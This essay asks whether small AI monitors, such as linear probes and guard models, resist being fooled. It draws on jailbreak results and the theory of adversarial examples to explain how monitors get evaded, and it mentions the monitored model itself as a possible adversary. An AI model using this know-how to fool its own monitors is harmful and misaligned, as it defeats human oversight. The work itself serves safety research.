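# Does Low Model Capacity Make AI Monitors Hard to Fool?

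## The claim that small monitors are hard to fool

Companies that run large language models use monitors to catch misuse and misbehaviour. A monitor is a system that reads a model's inputs, outputs or internal states and flags the harmful or untrustworthy ones. Developers rely on monitors because they cannot yet train a model to refuse every harmful request, and users keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safety training. Some monitors are themselves large language models, while others are very small. People sometimes argue that the small ones are safer because a simple monitor gives an adversary little to exploit. On this view, a small monitor is hard to fool and can therefore check a much larger model. The adversary may be a user who wants forbidden help or, in scenarios that worry safety researchers, the large model itself.

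### Guard models, judges and probes

A guard model is a separate language model trained to classify text as harmful or harmless. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark paper on the safety of reasoning models, lists several, including Meta's Llama Guard 4, which has 12 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, which comes in sizes from 0.6 to 8 billion. The guard built in *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) has 0.3 billion parameters and labels a text in a single pass, whereas the leading guards, at 7 to 27 billion, generate their verdicts as text.

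A judge is a language model that decides whether another model's answer is correct or acceptable. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Anthropic used judges in *Constitutional Classifiers++* to decide whether a jailbreak had worked. A language model wrote a rubric for each dangerous question, and further calls to a language model counted how many of the rubric's criteria an answer met. They classed an answer as harmful if it met at least half as many criteria as the answer of a model without safeguards.

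A linear probe is much simpler. While a neural network processes a text it computes long lists of intermediate numbers, its activations. The probe takes a weighted sum of them,

z = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₖaₖ + b,

and flags the text if z exceeds a threshold. The a's are activations, and training on labelled examples sets the weights w and the constant b. Cunningham and colleagues trained such a probe on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4, one of Anthropic's models, to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. To show how little a probe costs, they work through the case of a 27-billion-parameter model, which they take to have 46 layers of 4,096 activations each. A probe on all of these has about 188,000 weights and needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or part of a word). A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion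 operations, some 21,000 times as many.

Small monitors are attractive mainly because they need little computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, notes that checking every interaction with a comparably capable language model could double the cost. Anthropic reports that its first generation of classifiers added 23.7% to computation. Its later system, in which a probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier, adds about 1%. Small monitors are also fast. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) points out that a probe on the prompt finishes before the model produces the first token of its reply. Small monitors are also easier to inspect, since a linear probe's whole decision rule is one list of weights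 and one threshold. They would have all these advantages even if they were easy to fool.

### The argument, premise by premise

Set out in steps, the argument for the robustness of small monitors runs as follows.

1. A low-capacity monitor computes a simple function.
2. A simple function gives an adversary few ways to change the verdict while keeping the harm intact.
3. So the monitor is hard to fool.
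4. So it is a trustworthy check on a larger model.

The argument depends mainly on the second premise, whose last clause matters because an attacker can always get a harmless verdict by sending something harmless. It is harder to change the verdict and still get the forbidden help, since disguising a request or its answer can make the answer less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues measured this effect for two jailbreaks that split a request into fragments and disguise the answer. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of a set of very hard science questions correctly without the jailbreaks, but only 32.3% under one and 49% under the other. A monitor is therefore robust to the extent that the inputs that change its verdict also spoil the result for the attacker.

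A monitor with few weaknesses can still be easy to fool, because an adversary needs only one that is easy to find. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, worded each of 647 harmful requests at three levels of bluntness while holding the intent fixed. A linear probe flagged 94% of the bluntest versions and 43% of the most indirect ones. Softer wording caused this drop without anyone searching for a weakness in the probe, which shows that a very simple function can have a very simple weakness. The result does not favour large monitors over small ones, because guard models also flagged fewer of the indirect requests (Llama Guard 3, with 8 billion parameters, fell from 94% to 15%).

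### Five meanings of low capacity

Capacity is roughly the range of functions a model can represent. Whether the first premise is true depends on which of at least five possible measures of capacity one uses.

The commonest is the number of trained parameters. "Low capacity" without further qualification usually means that there are few of them.

A second meaning is a restricted function class, which learning theorists measure by its VC dimension (named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis). A class of classifiers shatters a finite set of points if, for every way of labelling the points as flagged or unflagged, some classifier in the class produces that labelling. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class can shatter. For example, straight lines in the plane shatter the three corners of a triangle, because they can produce all eight labellings. They cannot shatter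 any set of four points. With the corners of a square, for instance, no line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other. So the VC dimension of linear classifiers in the plane is 3. More generally, it is k + 1 in k dimensions.

A linear classifier in k dimensions has k + 1 parameters, which equals its VC dimension, but a University of Toronto lecture slide calls the match a coincidence. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) gives a counterexample with a single parameter θ and infinite VC dimension: a classifier that flags a number x whenever sin(θx) is positive. If x lies between 0 and 1 and θ is π times 2ᵐ, the verdict depends only on the m-th binary digit of x. For any number d, we can therefore choose d values of x so that their digits in each of the first 2ᵈ positions give a different one of the 2ᵈ possible labellings. We add a final 1 to each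 value so that the sine is never exactly zero. Each labelling then has its own θ, so the classifier can produce all of them.

A third meaning of low capacity is small weights, or a large margin. The margin is the distance between the training examples and the boundary at which the verdict changes. For a linear classifier, that distance is the score z, measured from the threshold, divided by the length of the weight vector, so smaller weights at the same scores give a wider margin. Bartlett's *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important* showed that when a large neural network fits its training data closely with small weights, its performance on new data depends on the size of the weights, not their number. Both this result and the VC dimension concern new examples from the same source as the training data. An adversary picks examples from wherever the classifier is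 weakest, so neither establishes the second premise.

A fourth meaning is low capability, which is about what a model can do or understand in practice. It does not follow from parameter count. Llama Guard 3 and the Qwen3Guard version that Karne tested both have 8 billion parameters, but with equally strict thresholds, Llama Guard 3 flagged 15% of the indirect requests and Qwen3Guard flagged 40%.

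The fifth is little total computation from raw input to verdict. By this measure the linear probe is far larger, because the total includes the 27-billion-parameter model that supplies its activations. The probe itself takes 377,000 operations per token, while the model takes about 54 billion, by the usual rule of two operations per parameter.

The probe has low capacity in some of the five senses but not in others. It has few trained parameters by the standards of language models. Its function class is less restricted than the word "linear" suggests, since a probe on a single layer of 4,096 activations has a VC dimension of 4,097, while the largest training sets of Mishra and colleagues held 4,000 examples. A probe of that width could reproduce almost any labelling of those examples, including a nonsensical one. Mishra and colleagues restrained it by penalizing large weights during training,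 which limits capacity in the third sense. Most of the probe's capability and computation comes from the large model. The probe is a simple function of the activations, but computing its output from a user's text takes a very large neural network followed by a weighted sum.

Mishra and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on weighted counts of words and word pairs. The first premise is true of this monitor because the whole process from text to verdict is simple. It is true of the probe only if we consider just the steps after the activations, which users cannot set directly.

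### Two other virtues of a simple monitor

Being hard to fool is easy to confuse with other good properties. For example, a sufficiently weak model may be unable to deceive its overseers on purpose. That makes it less likely to betray them, but an outsider may still be able to mislead it.

Simple monitors are also easy to analyse, which is why researchers who study the insides of neural networks first adopted linear probes. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026), a study of how models represent direction and orientation, gives the standard reason: a more expressive probe might solve the task by itself, so its success would not show that the information was present in the activations. The study also tried non-linear probes, which were more accurate but led to the same conclusions. Avoiding this ambiguity is a good reason for scientists to prefer simple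 probes, but it has no bearing on attacks. If anything, simplicity helps an attacker who obtains the weights, because the attacker can read them as easily as an auditor can.

### Who says something like this

Among major developers, Anthropic has come closest to making this claim. In January 2026 it announced a new classifier system and described the system's internal probes as "harder to fool". Anthropic argues that attackers can craft inputs that manipulate the model's final output, but that its internal representations are much harder to manipulate. This argument depends on the probe's access to activations, not its size, so it would apply just as well to a large network that read the same activations. Anthropic also reports 1,700 hours of attack testing, but the testing targeted the whole system, including the larger classifier behind the probe, so it does not measure how much the probe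 contributed to the result.

A paper from a 2024 NeurIPS workshop comes closer to a direct comparison. *Activation Monitoring* reports that simple probes were competitive with strong text classifiers in accuracy and withstood adversarial pressure better, whatever level of access the attacker had. But the probes were both simpler than the text classifiers and read activations instead of text. The paper's subtitle, which refers to the "advantages of using internal representations", concerns the second difference. *Loop as a Bridge* (2026) applies the same idea to cases where the monitored model is the adversary, arguing that a language model can less easily fake its internal representations than its output. But it adds that the advantage of probes often disappears on slightly different data.

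Other researchers at the same companies are more doubtful. Kramár and colleagues hold that large language models are inherently more robust than probes to distribution shift (a difference between the data a monitor was trained on and the data it meets in use) because they are more general. They also state that their improvements to probes do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, which are designed against the particular monitor in use. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn in an earlier Anthropic study, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, that probes could do worse than separate classifiers under direct attack, partly because they sit inside the model that the attacker is already attacking.

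It is unsettled how much monitors benefit from access to activations. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) kept the large model and the monitor design fixed and varied which run of the model supplied the activations. Monitors received activations either from the run that produced the behaviour or from a rerun on a paraphrased or reformatted transcript, or with an added system prompt. The original run gave a consistent advantage over the strongest substitute, but only of up to 0.014 in AUROC, the probability that a monitor scores a random positive example above a random negative one. The advantage was larger on examples where paraphrasing changed the model's behaviour. The experiments included no attackers, and the substitute runs used the same large model. A good part of what a monitor gains from activations may therefore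 come from the large model's processing of the text, which would not be a benefit of using a small monitor.

### The monitor that flags everything

A monitor that flags every input has no trained parameters and performs almost no computation. Its function class contains a single function, so its VC dimension is 0. No adversary can make it miss, so its attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that get past it, is always zero. This monitor satisfies the first three steps of the argument but is worthless, because it also flags every harmless input. The fourth step therefore does not follow from the third, and an attack success rate means little without the false alarm rate, the share of harmless inputs that the monitor flags.

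Real monitors can approach this limit to varying degrees. Mishra and colleagues tested Latent Guard, a small classifier that compares a prompt's activations with the averages for harmful and harmless prompts. They gave it harmful and harmless requests in the same jailbreak-style wrapping, then added its miss rate (the share of harmful requests it passed) to the share of harmless requests it flagged. A coin flip gives a sum of 1, and so does the monitor that flags everything. Latent Guard scored between 0.78 and 0.96 on fifteen models, against 0.50 for Llama Guard 3. On some models it erred mainly by passing harmful prompts. On others it erred mainly by flagging harmless ones, so it would have looked robust there if judged only by its miss rate.

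A fair comparison between a small and a large monitor must therefore match their false alarm rates. Karne set every monitor's threshold to flag 1% of the same 10,000 harmless prompts. Even with matched rates, the comparison depends on which harmless prompts are used. Cunningham and colleagues calibrated their probe and two larger classifiers to refuse 0.1% of ordinary chat, but the probe still flagged more of the harmless scientific requests than the classifiers did.

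The monitors should also have similar clean accuracy, meaning accuracy on inputs that nobody has tampered with. If a monitor already misses plainly worded requests, its attack success rate will include those misses as well as any caused by the attack. The experiments of Mishra and colleagues avoid this problem, because every monitor had an AUROC of 0.96 or more on held-out prompts of the familiar kind. On reworded prompts, the monitors with the most training data ranged from 0.65 to about 0.81, and differences in clean accuracy cannot explain a gap of that size.

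Both monitors in a comparison also need the same input. Anthropic's older system used one classifier for prompts and a smaller one that read only the replies. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with a single classifier, built from the same model as the old prompt classifier, that read each reply together with its prompt. Human attackers then found 0.0089 serious vulnerabilities per thousand attempts, down from 0.0187. If the new classifier had also been smaller, readers could easily have attributed the improvement to its size instead of its input.

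Training data can have an even larger effect. Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on harmful and harmless requests at all levels of bluntness. Qwen3Guard then caught 89% of the harmful requests that the protected model would answer, up from 24%, with no change in its size.

Few comparisons meet all of these conditions. Mishra and colleagues come close in one case, where they trained the same kind of linear classifier on the same examples, once using activations and once using sentence embeddings (numerical summaries of a text from a separate, much smaller model). At matched false alarm rates, the two caught nearly the same share of the harmful reworded prompts, 31.5% and 32.7%, though activations helped with requests wrapped in persuasive arguments. But both classifiers' inputs came from the same text, and neither classifier faced an attacker, since all the rewordings existed beforehand.

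The remaining condition, an adaptive attacker who spends equal effort on each monitor, is the hardest to meet. Cunningham and colleagues compared their probe with larger classifiers on a fixed collection of about 7,000 recorded exchanges, so nobody could adjust an attack to the probe's verdicts. They also tested complete systems against live attackers, and those results show why effort has to be equal. Attackers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in the oldest system in 695,000 attempts, and one in the newest in 198,000. The oldest system therefore had 13 times as many known vulnerabilities, but less than four times as many per attempt, and even that ratio is uncertain because it rests on a single vulnerability in the newest system.

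## How easily a linear classifier can be fooled

We can calculate exactly whether a linear classifier's simplicity leaves an attacker few useful ways to change its verdict, at least when the attacker changes numbers rather than words.

### The smallest change that flips a verdict

The classifier's score for an input x is z = w·x + b, where w·x is the weighted sum and b absorbs the threshold, so the classifier flags x when z is positive. An attacker who adds a change δ to the input moves the score by w·δ, and flips the verdict when w·δ has the opposite sign to z and a larger magnitude. How large δ must be depends on how we measure its size. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), an account of deep learning theory, therefore treats the measure and the permitted size as part of any claim of robustness.

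Suppose the attacker can change each coordinate by at most ε. The best attack changes every coordinate by the full ε, using the sign of its weight to choose the direction that pushes the score toward the decision boundary. This moves the score by ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|), so the smallest ε that reaches the boundary is |z| divided by the sum of the absolute weights, where z is the original score.

Now suppose the limit applies to the total length of the change, √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²). The best attack moves the input straight along w, and the smallest sufficient length is the input's margin, |z| divided by the length of w. Both results are cases of one formula:

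smallest change that flips the verdict = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖*

The denominator is the dual norm of w, the most that a change of size 1 can move the score. For example, suppose the weights are (3, 4) and the score is 10. If the limit applies to each coordinate separately, the attacker needs to change each one by 10/7, or about 1.43. If it applies to the total length of the change, the attacker needs a length of 10/5 = 2. If it applies to the sum of the absolute changes, the dual norm is the largest absolute weight, so the attacker changes only the second coordinate, by 10/4 = 2.5.

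The formula also counts changes that remove the harm, which the second premise excludes. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro, 2025) analyzes attacks without those changes. It assumes that a second linear rule, with weights v, gives the true answer, and it allows only changes that leave that rule's score the same. If the length of the change is also limited, the attacker can exploit only the part of w at right angles to v. If w points exactly along v, that part is zero and no attack exists.

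The second premise is therefore true of a linear monitor that has learned exactly the right rule. A rule that is only nearly right gives much less protection when inputs have many dimensions. Suppose the inputs are random, with 10,000 coordinates, and the monitor's weights have a correlation of 0.99 with the true ones. By the formula of Vilucchio and colleagues, a change 5% as long as the input can flip about half of all verdicts without affecting the true score. More training data brings the weights closer to the true ones, but under their assumptions no finite amount makes the match perfect.

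### Many small changes in high dimension

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that linearity is enough to make image classifiers fail when their inputs change imperceptibly. When researchers first discovered these failures, many blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. If a linear classifier has n weights of average absolute size m, changing every input coordinate by ε can move the score by εmn. With enough coordinates, these tiny changes can add up to a large change in the score.

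"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" reports a test of logistic regression, a linear classifier that turns its score into a probability, on handwritten 3s and 7s with pixel values between 0 and 1. The classifier got 1.6% of the ordinary images wrong. Changing each pixel by 0.25 to fool it raised the error rate to 99%, though people can still read digits changed this much. On all ten digits, with the same size of change, a linear classifier had an error rate of 99.9% and a deeper network had 89.4%, so the simpler model was no harder to fool.

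Goodfellow and colleagues also rejected the intuition behind the argument for small monitors, writing that a low-capacity model can make many different confident predictions, though many people think otherwise. A linear score keeps growing as the input moves in the direction of the weights, so a linear classifier can be most confident far from anything in its training data. They compared this with a shallow radial basis function network, whose confidence falls with distance from a stored centre. It misread 55.4% of the altered digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, against 79.3% for the linear classifier. Both models have low capacity, so the difference in confidence comes from the shape of the functions they compute. However, the radial network generalizes poorly to new examples.

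Researchers dispute that the linear argument explains what happens in deep networks. A typical deep network consists of many linear pieces, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the path from an image to its adversarial version crosses many of them, more than a path in a random direction does. A linear classifier has only one piece, so this objection does not apply to it.

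*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) challenges the linear case, calling the formal argument unconvincing and describing classes of images on which linear models do not have the problem. One gap in the argument is that adding coordinates increases the attacker's effect on the score, but if the new coordinates are as informative as the old ones, the score grows just as fast. The attacker then needs a change of the same size as before. High dimension helps the attacker less directly, by letting a classifier become accurate through adding up many weak clues, each of which a tiny change can cancel.

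### An accurate classifier that tiny changes defeat

*Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) gives an example that we can work out exactly. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each coordinate of the input independently equals y with probability 0.51 and −y with probability 0.49. The classifier adds up the coordinates and predicts the sign of the sum.

With 40,000 coordinates and y equal to +1, each coordinate has a mean of 0.51 − 0.49 = 0.02 and a standard deviation of almost exactly 1. (Nakkiran's text gives the mean as 0.01, but the definition implies 0.02.) The sum therefore has a mean of 800 and a standard deviation of about 200. The classifier errs only when the sum falls at least four standard deviations below its mean, which happens about 3 times in 100,000.

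Random noise barely affects the classifier. If we add a random number between −0.5 and 0.5 to every coordinate, the additions mostly cancel, so the standard deviation of the sum rises only from 200 to about 208, and the error rate rises to about 6 in 100,000. An attacker who chooses the changes can succeed with much smaller ones. Subtracting just over 0.02 from every coordinate lowers the sum by just over 800, which flips the classifier's answer in a typical case. Subtracting 0.03 makes the classifier wrong about 98% of the time.

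This difference between random and chosen changes is general. Franceschi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise*, showed that a linear classifier with randomly chosen weights tolerates random noise about √n times as long as the distance to its boundary. In Nakkiran's example, a typical input lies 800/200 = 4 from the boundary and √n is 200, so a random change would have to be about 800 long to change the classification, which is four times the length of the input. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reaches a similar result for accuracy. In a simple high-dimensional model, a linear classifier can resist any fixed share of the possible changes below 100% with almost no loss of accuracy, but resisting every change causes a loss that does not vanish. A monitor that passes thousands of tests with random variations may therefore still fail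 on the first deliberately chosen one.

Choosing other weights does not solve this problem. Nakkiran proves that when the attacker can change each coordinate by up to 0.5, every linear classifier has an error rate above some fixed level, however many coordinates there are. The most robust ones are nearly useless. A classifier that uses a single coordinate withstands any change of less than 1, but it is wrong 49% of the time even without an attack. Adding up three coordinates lowers the ordinary error rate only to 48.5% and raises the error rate under attack to 87%, because the attacker succeeds unless all three match the label.

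*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) gives a general reason for this trade-off. It proves that a linear classifier's robustness has an upper limit, which depends on the distance between the average inputs of the two classes. In Nakkiran's example these averages are 8 apart, so the typical distance of 4 from the boundary is about the best an accurate linear classifier can achieve. The limit rises with the error rate, since a classifier that always gives the same verdict, like the monitor that flags everything, is perfectly robust.

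Another classifier is both robust and accurate on this task. It rounds each coordinate to −1 or +1, whichever is nearer, and then adds them up. Rounding undoes every change smaller than 1, so the error rate under attack returns to 3 in 100,000. The rounding step makes the classifier nonlinear but adds no trained parameters, so the robust classifier has the same capacity as the fragile one by parameter count. Rounding works only because each coordinate has just two possible values. Nakkiran gives a second construction in which robustness takes exponentially more computation.

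### Few strong features or many weak ones

Nakkiran's linear classifiers are fragile because every feature they can use is weak. Suppose we add one strong coordinate, also −1 or +1, that agrees with the label in 99,997 of 100,000 cases. A classifier that puts all its weight on this coordinate is as accurate as the sum of the 40,000 weak ones, but it withstands changes of up to 1 in every coordinate, 50 times as much as the sum can withstand. Both classifiers belong to the same class of linear functions on the same inputs, so the VC dimension of that class cannot explain why only one is robust.

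*Sparsity-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Linear Classifiers* (2018) describes a defence for inputs whose signal is concentrated in K of N dimensions. Keeping only the strong components reduces the effect of per-coordinate attacks to about K/N of its former size, or somewhat more than that if the attacker knows about the defence.

But the strong coordinate is an advantage only when the limit applies to the change in each coordinate separately. The table shows the smallest change that moves a typical input to the decision boundary.

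| What the limit applies to | Sum of 40,000 weak coordinates | One strong coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Change in each coordinate | 0.02 | 1 |
| Total length of the change | 4 | 1 |
| Number of coordinates switched between −1 and +1 | 400 | 1 |

If the strong coordinate took the values −10 and +10 instead, the classifier that relies on it would have the larger margin in the first two rows. An attacker who could switch that one coordinate would still fool it.

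Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017), in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, found the same reversal in practice. They trained linear classifiers to detect spam from 200 words and malicious PDF files from counts of 114 keywords. In both tasks the attacker wants to alter as few features as possible, and evenly spread weights are safer because they force the attacker to alter more. The classifier whose training penalized its largest weight lost accuracy most slowly as the number of altered features grew. Relying on a few strong features is good protection when the attacker instead makes small changes to every feature.

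### Training with a penalty on large weights

Mishra and colleagues penalized large weights during training, a technique called regularization. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2009) proved in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* that, for one standard kind of linear classifier, this is the same as training against an adversary.

A support vector machine assigns each training example a loss of zero if the example lies far enough on the correct side of the boundary. Otherwise the loss grows in proportion to the shortfall. Training minimizes the total loss plus a penalty c‖w‖ on the weights w. Xu and colleagues compared this with a second procedure, which minimizes the largest total loss an adversary can cause by shifting the training inputs. The sizes of the shifts, measured in the dual of the penalty's norm, can add up to at most c. The two procedures give the same classifier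 if no linear classifier gets every training example right.

The proof relies on the fact that, under that condition, any choice of weights puts at least one example on the wrong side of the boundary, where any further push adds to the loss in full. The adversary can do no better than use the whole budget on that example, which raises the total loss by exactly c‖w‖. Penalizing the length of w therefore guards against shifts of limited length, while penalizing the sum of the absolute weights guards against limited shifts in each coordinate. *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (2022) finds that for regression models, which predict numbers instead of classes, training against per-coordinate changes closely resembles the lasso, a standard method that also penalizes the sum of the absolute weights.

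Of the five senses of low capacity, small weights thus have a mathematical link to robustness, but the link is limited because all the training examples share the adversary's budget. With 4,000 examples, the average shift is at most c/4,000. An attacker who faces the finished classifier has a fresh budget for every input. Xu and colleagues note that giving each training example its own budget could multiply the penalty by the number of examples. Regularization also only selects among linear classifiers, and in Nakkiran's original example none of them is both accurate and robust.

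Linearity does let us compute the worst case. An auditor with the weights can divide each test input's score by their dual norm and list exactly which verdicts an attacker could flip within a given limit. The auditor doesn't need to search for attacks, and no future attack within that limit can flip any other verdicts on those inputs. This is a considerable advantage over large networks. *Position* (2025), a critique of research on attacks and defences, argues that even robustness to small numerical changes remains largely unsolved and that many evaluations of defences lack rigour.

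But a worst case that is easy to compute may still be bad. In Nakkiran's example, the auditor would immediately find that changing each coordinate by about 0.02 defeats the classifier. An attacker with the weights can do the same calculation. Lowd and Meek proved in *Adversarial Learning* that even an attacker who sees only a linear classifier's verdicts can find close to the smallest change that gets past it, with a number of queries that grows only polynomially.

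### Why limits on numbers do not carry over to text

People who try to get past a language model's monitor do it by choosing words, and a word can't be changed by 0.02. For a classifier that counts words, the nearest equivalent to limiting the size of a change is limiting the number of words changed. But adding words may take an attacker almost no effort. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek tested two linear filters with nearly 290,000 features and found that adding 150 words or fewer, while leaving the original message intact, got half of the blocked spam through.

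The number of changed words is also a poor measure of whether a text is still harmful, because adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning and a complete rewording can preserve it, as Karne's softened requests did. Real attackers can change as many words as they like, so a monitor that no small edit can fool may still miss a thorough paraphrase.

When the classifier reads a neural network's numerical summary of the text, the formula can also err in the other direction. It assumes that the attacker can move the numbers freely, whereas a user can produce only those combinations that some text produces. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, adapt the formula to this case. They treat paraphrases of a text as small continuous movements and use a second embedding model to measure how far each one departs from the original meaning.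 If η is the permitted departure and γ the classifier's margin, a paraphrase can flip the verdict when

η√Σ > γ

where √Σ is the furthest that paraphrases can push the score per unit of permitted departure, with w scaled to length 1. Σ depends on both embedding models as well as on w. If harmless rewording moves the first model's output a long way along w, even a wide margin gives little protection. If it hardly moves the output in that direction, a narrow margin may be enough.

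This condition is exact only for a linear approximation around each text, and it relies on the second model to recognize when the meaning has changed. In practice, an attacker or auditor tries a finite list of paraphrases. If one changes the verdict, the classifier can be fooled, but a failed search proves little unless the list densely covers the possible paraphrases.

A classifier that is robust to changes in intermediate numbers is not automatically robust to changes in the input. Xu and colleagues proposed a theorem that directly linked the two for nonlinear support vector machines, but *Comment on "Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines"* (Forghani and Sadoghi, 2013) gave a counterexample. For a linear probe on a language model, the weights give the exact worst case over all possible activations, but the worst case over texts also depends on which activations a user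 can produce, which is a property of the language model.

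## Whether robustness requires capacity

A linear monitor that has learned exactly the right rule resists every attack that leaves the harm intact, but that rule may be too complex for any small model to represent. Nakkiran lists three possible reasons why training yields accurate classifiers more readily than robust ones: robust classifiers may need more training data, take more computation to find, or have to be more complex. A developer can collect more data or use more computation, but neither lets a small model represent a rule that is too complex for it.

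### An easy clue and a hard rule

In Nakkiran's example of many weak coordinates, rounding was enough to make the classifier robust, so robustness required almost no extra capacity. A second construction shows that it can require far more. Each input contains a random string z of n bits, and a function g assigns every string a label, 0 or 1. The string is preceded by one extra number, εg(z), which is 0 when the label is 0 and ε when the label is 1. A classifier that uses only this number makes no mistakes on ordinary inputs.

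An attacker who can change every coordinate by up to ε can give the extra number the same value in every input, so that it no longer reveals the label. If ε is small, say 0.1, rounding still recovers the bits of z. A model can therefore still find the correct label, but only by computing g(z).

Nakkiran chooses a function g that no program can compute noticeably better than guessing without running for exponential time. A randomly chosen function works because it is effectively a lookup table with no pattern to exploit, and for 100-bit strings that table has about 10³⁰ entries. Every classifier that is feasible to run is then wrong on almost half of the attacked inputs, even though a trivial classifier makes no errors on ordinary inputs. In a more elaborate version, each coordinate looks uniformly random by itself, so the clue is not obvious, and the easy classifier also withstands random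 noise.

Capacity here means the total computation from raw input to verdict. The example proves that robustness can require more capacity, but not that it does for detecting harmful text. Nakkiran concedes that such a function is "unlikely to appear in Nature". A more realistic g would be hard only for networks up to a certain size.

Monitoring resembles the example in one respect, because blunt wording is an easy clue to a harmful request but a user can remove it by softening the wording. The monitor then has to work out what the answer would help someone do, which is harder than spotting a word, though nobody knows how much computation it takes. A linear probe need not do this work itself if the large model has already done it and its activations contain the result. The example therefore counts most against small monitors that read raw text.

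### Small networks trained against attacks

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) gives a geometric reason to expect that robustness requires capacity. If an attacker can change each coordinate by up to ε, every training point becomes a box with sides of length 2ε, and a robust classifier must keep the whole box on the correct side of its boundary. A straight line that separates the points may cut through the boxes, so separating the boxes may require a more complicated boundary.

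Mądry and colleagues tested this with adversarial training, which trains a classifier on inputs chosen to fool it. For each image, projected gradient descent takes repeated small steps in the direction that increases the classifier's loss, and pulls the image back whenever it exceeds the permitted change. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered image. Their first network for handwritten digits had two layers with 2 and 4 filters and a layer of 64 hidden units, and they kept doubling its size. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

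Small networks could classify digits accurately after ordinary training, but after adversarial training they gave the same answer for every image, much like the monitor that flags everything. Larger networks reached a lower loss under attack. One with layers of 32 and 64 filters and 1,024 hidden units classified 89.3% of the digits correctly under the strongest attack. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, a network classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly but only 45.8% under attack.

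*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) compared networks up to twice the normal size and found that adversarially trained ones became more robust as they grew, with some exceptions under multi-step attacks. Among networks trained in the ordinary way, an intermediate size was the most robust. These results give no reason to expect a larger monitor to be harder to fool if it was never trained against attacks.

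The apparent benefit of capacity also depends on the attack. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) found that widening a seven-layer network made it more resistant to simple gradient-based attacks, but not to the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a very small change that fools the network. The paper concludes that extra capacity brings no real robustness. That conclusion is too broad for adversarially trained networks. Mądry and colleagues' digit network kept 94% accuracy under an attack that used Carlini and Wagner's objective, although they report this figure for only one network size.

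Poor robustness caused by too little data can be mistaken for a lack of capacity. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained a network on CIFAR-10 that had enough capacity to fit its training images even under attack, but it classified only 47% of new images correctly under the same attack.

They also proved that a lack of training data can be the only obstacle to robustness. In their setup, the inputs of two classes scatter around two opposite centres in d dimensions. Without an attacker, one training example is enough to find a linear classifier with an error rate of at most 1%. If an attacker can change each coordinate by a fixed small amount, every learning method needs a number of examples that grows roughly as √d to resist the attack, whatever the size of its model. With that many examples, a linear classifier has an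 error rate of at most 1% even under attack.

Linear classifiers succeed here because the class averages differ by about 2 in a typical coordinate, while the attacker can change each coordinate by at most 0.25. In Nakkiran's example of weak coordinates, the averages differ by 0.04 and the attacker can change each coordinate by 0.5. So whether robustness needs a complex classifier depends on how large the difference between the classes is compared with the change the attacker can make.

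### A lower limit on the size of smooth models

*A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) contains the best-known theorem in favour of large models. The theorem concerns a model's Lipschitz constant, which is the most the model's output can change per unit of distance the input moves. For a linear classifier's score, this is the length of the weight vector. If the constant is small, an attacker has to move the input a long way to change the output much.

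Suppose a model with p parameters learns from n examples in d dimensions. If it fits the training data more closely than the noise in the labels should allow, then, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors,

Lipschitz constant ≥ √(nd/p)

Matching n labels generally takes about n parameters, but matching them while keeping the Lipschitz constant small takes about nd.

The proof starts from isoperimetry, a property that holds for Gaussian data and for points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere. On such data, a function with a small Lipschitz constant L is close to its average almost everywhere. If the labels are randomly +1 or −1, the chance that a given function of this kind matches all n of them is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A family with p parameters contains roughly exp(p) noticeably different functions, so one of them is likely to match the labels only if p is at least about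 nd/L², which rearranges to the bound. The bound is nearly the best possible, because a function can store the training set as a small bump at each point, which matches the labels smoothly with n(d + 1) parameters.

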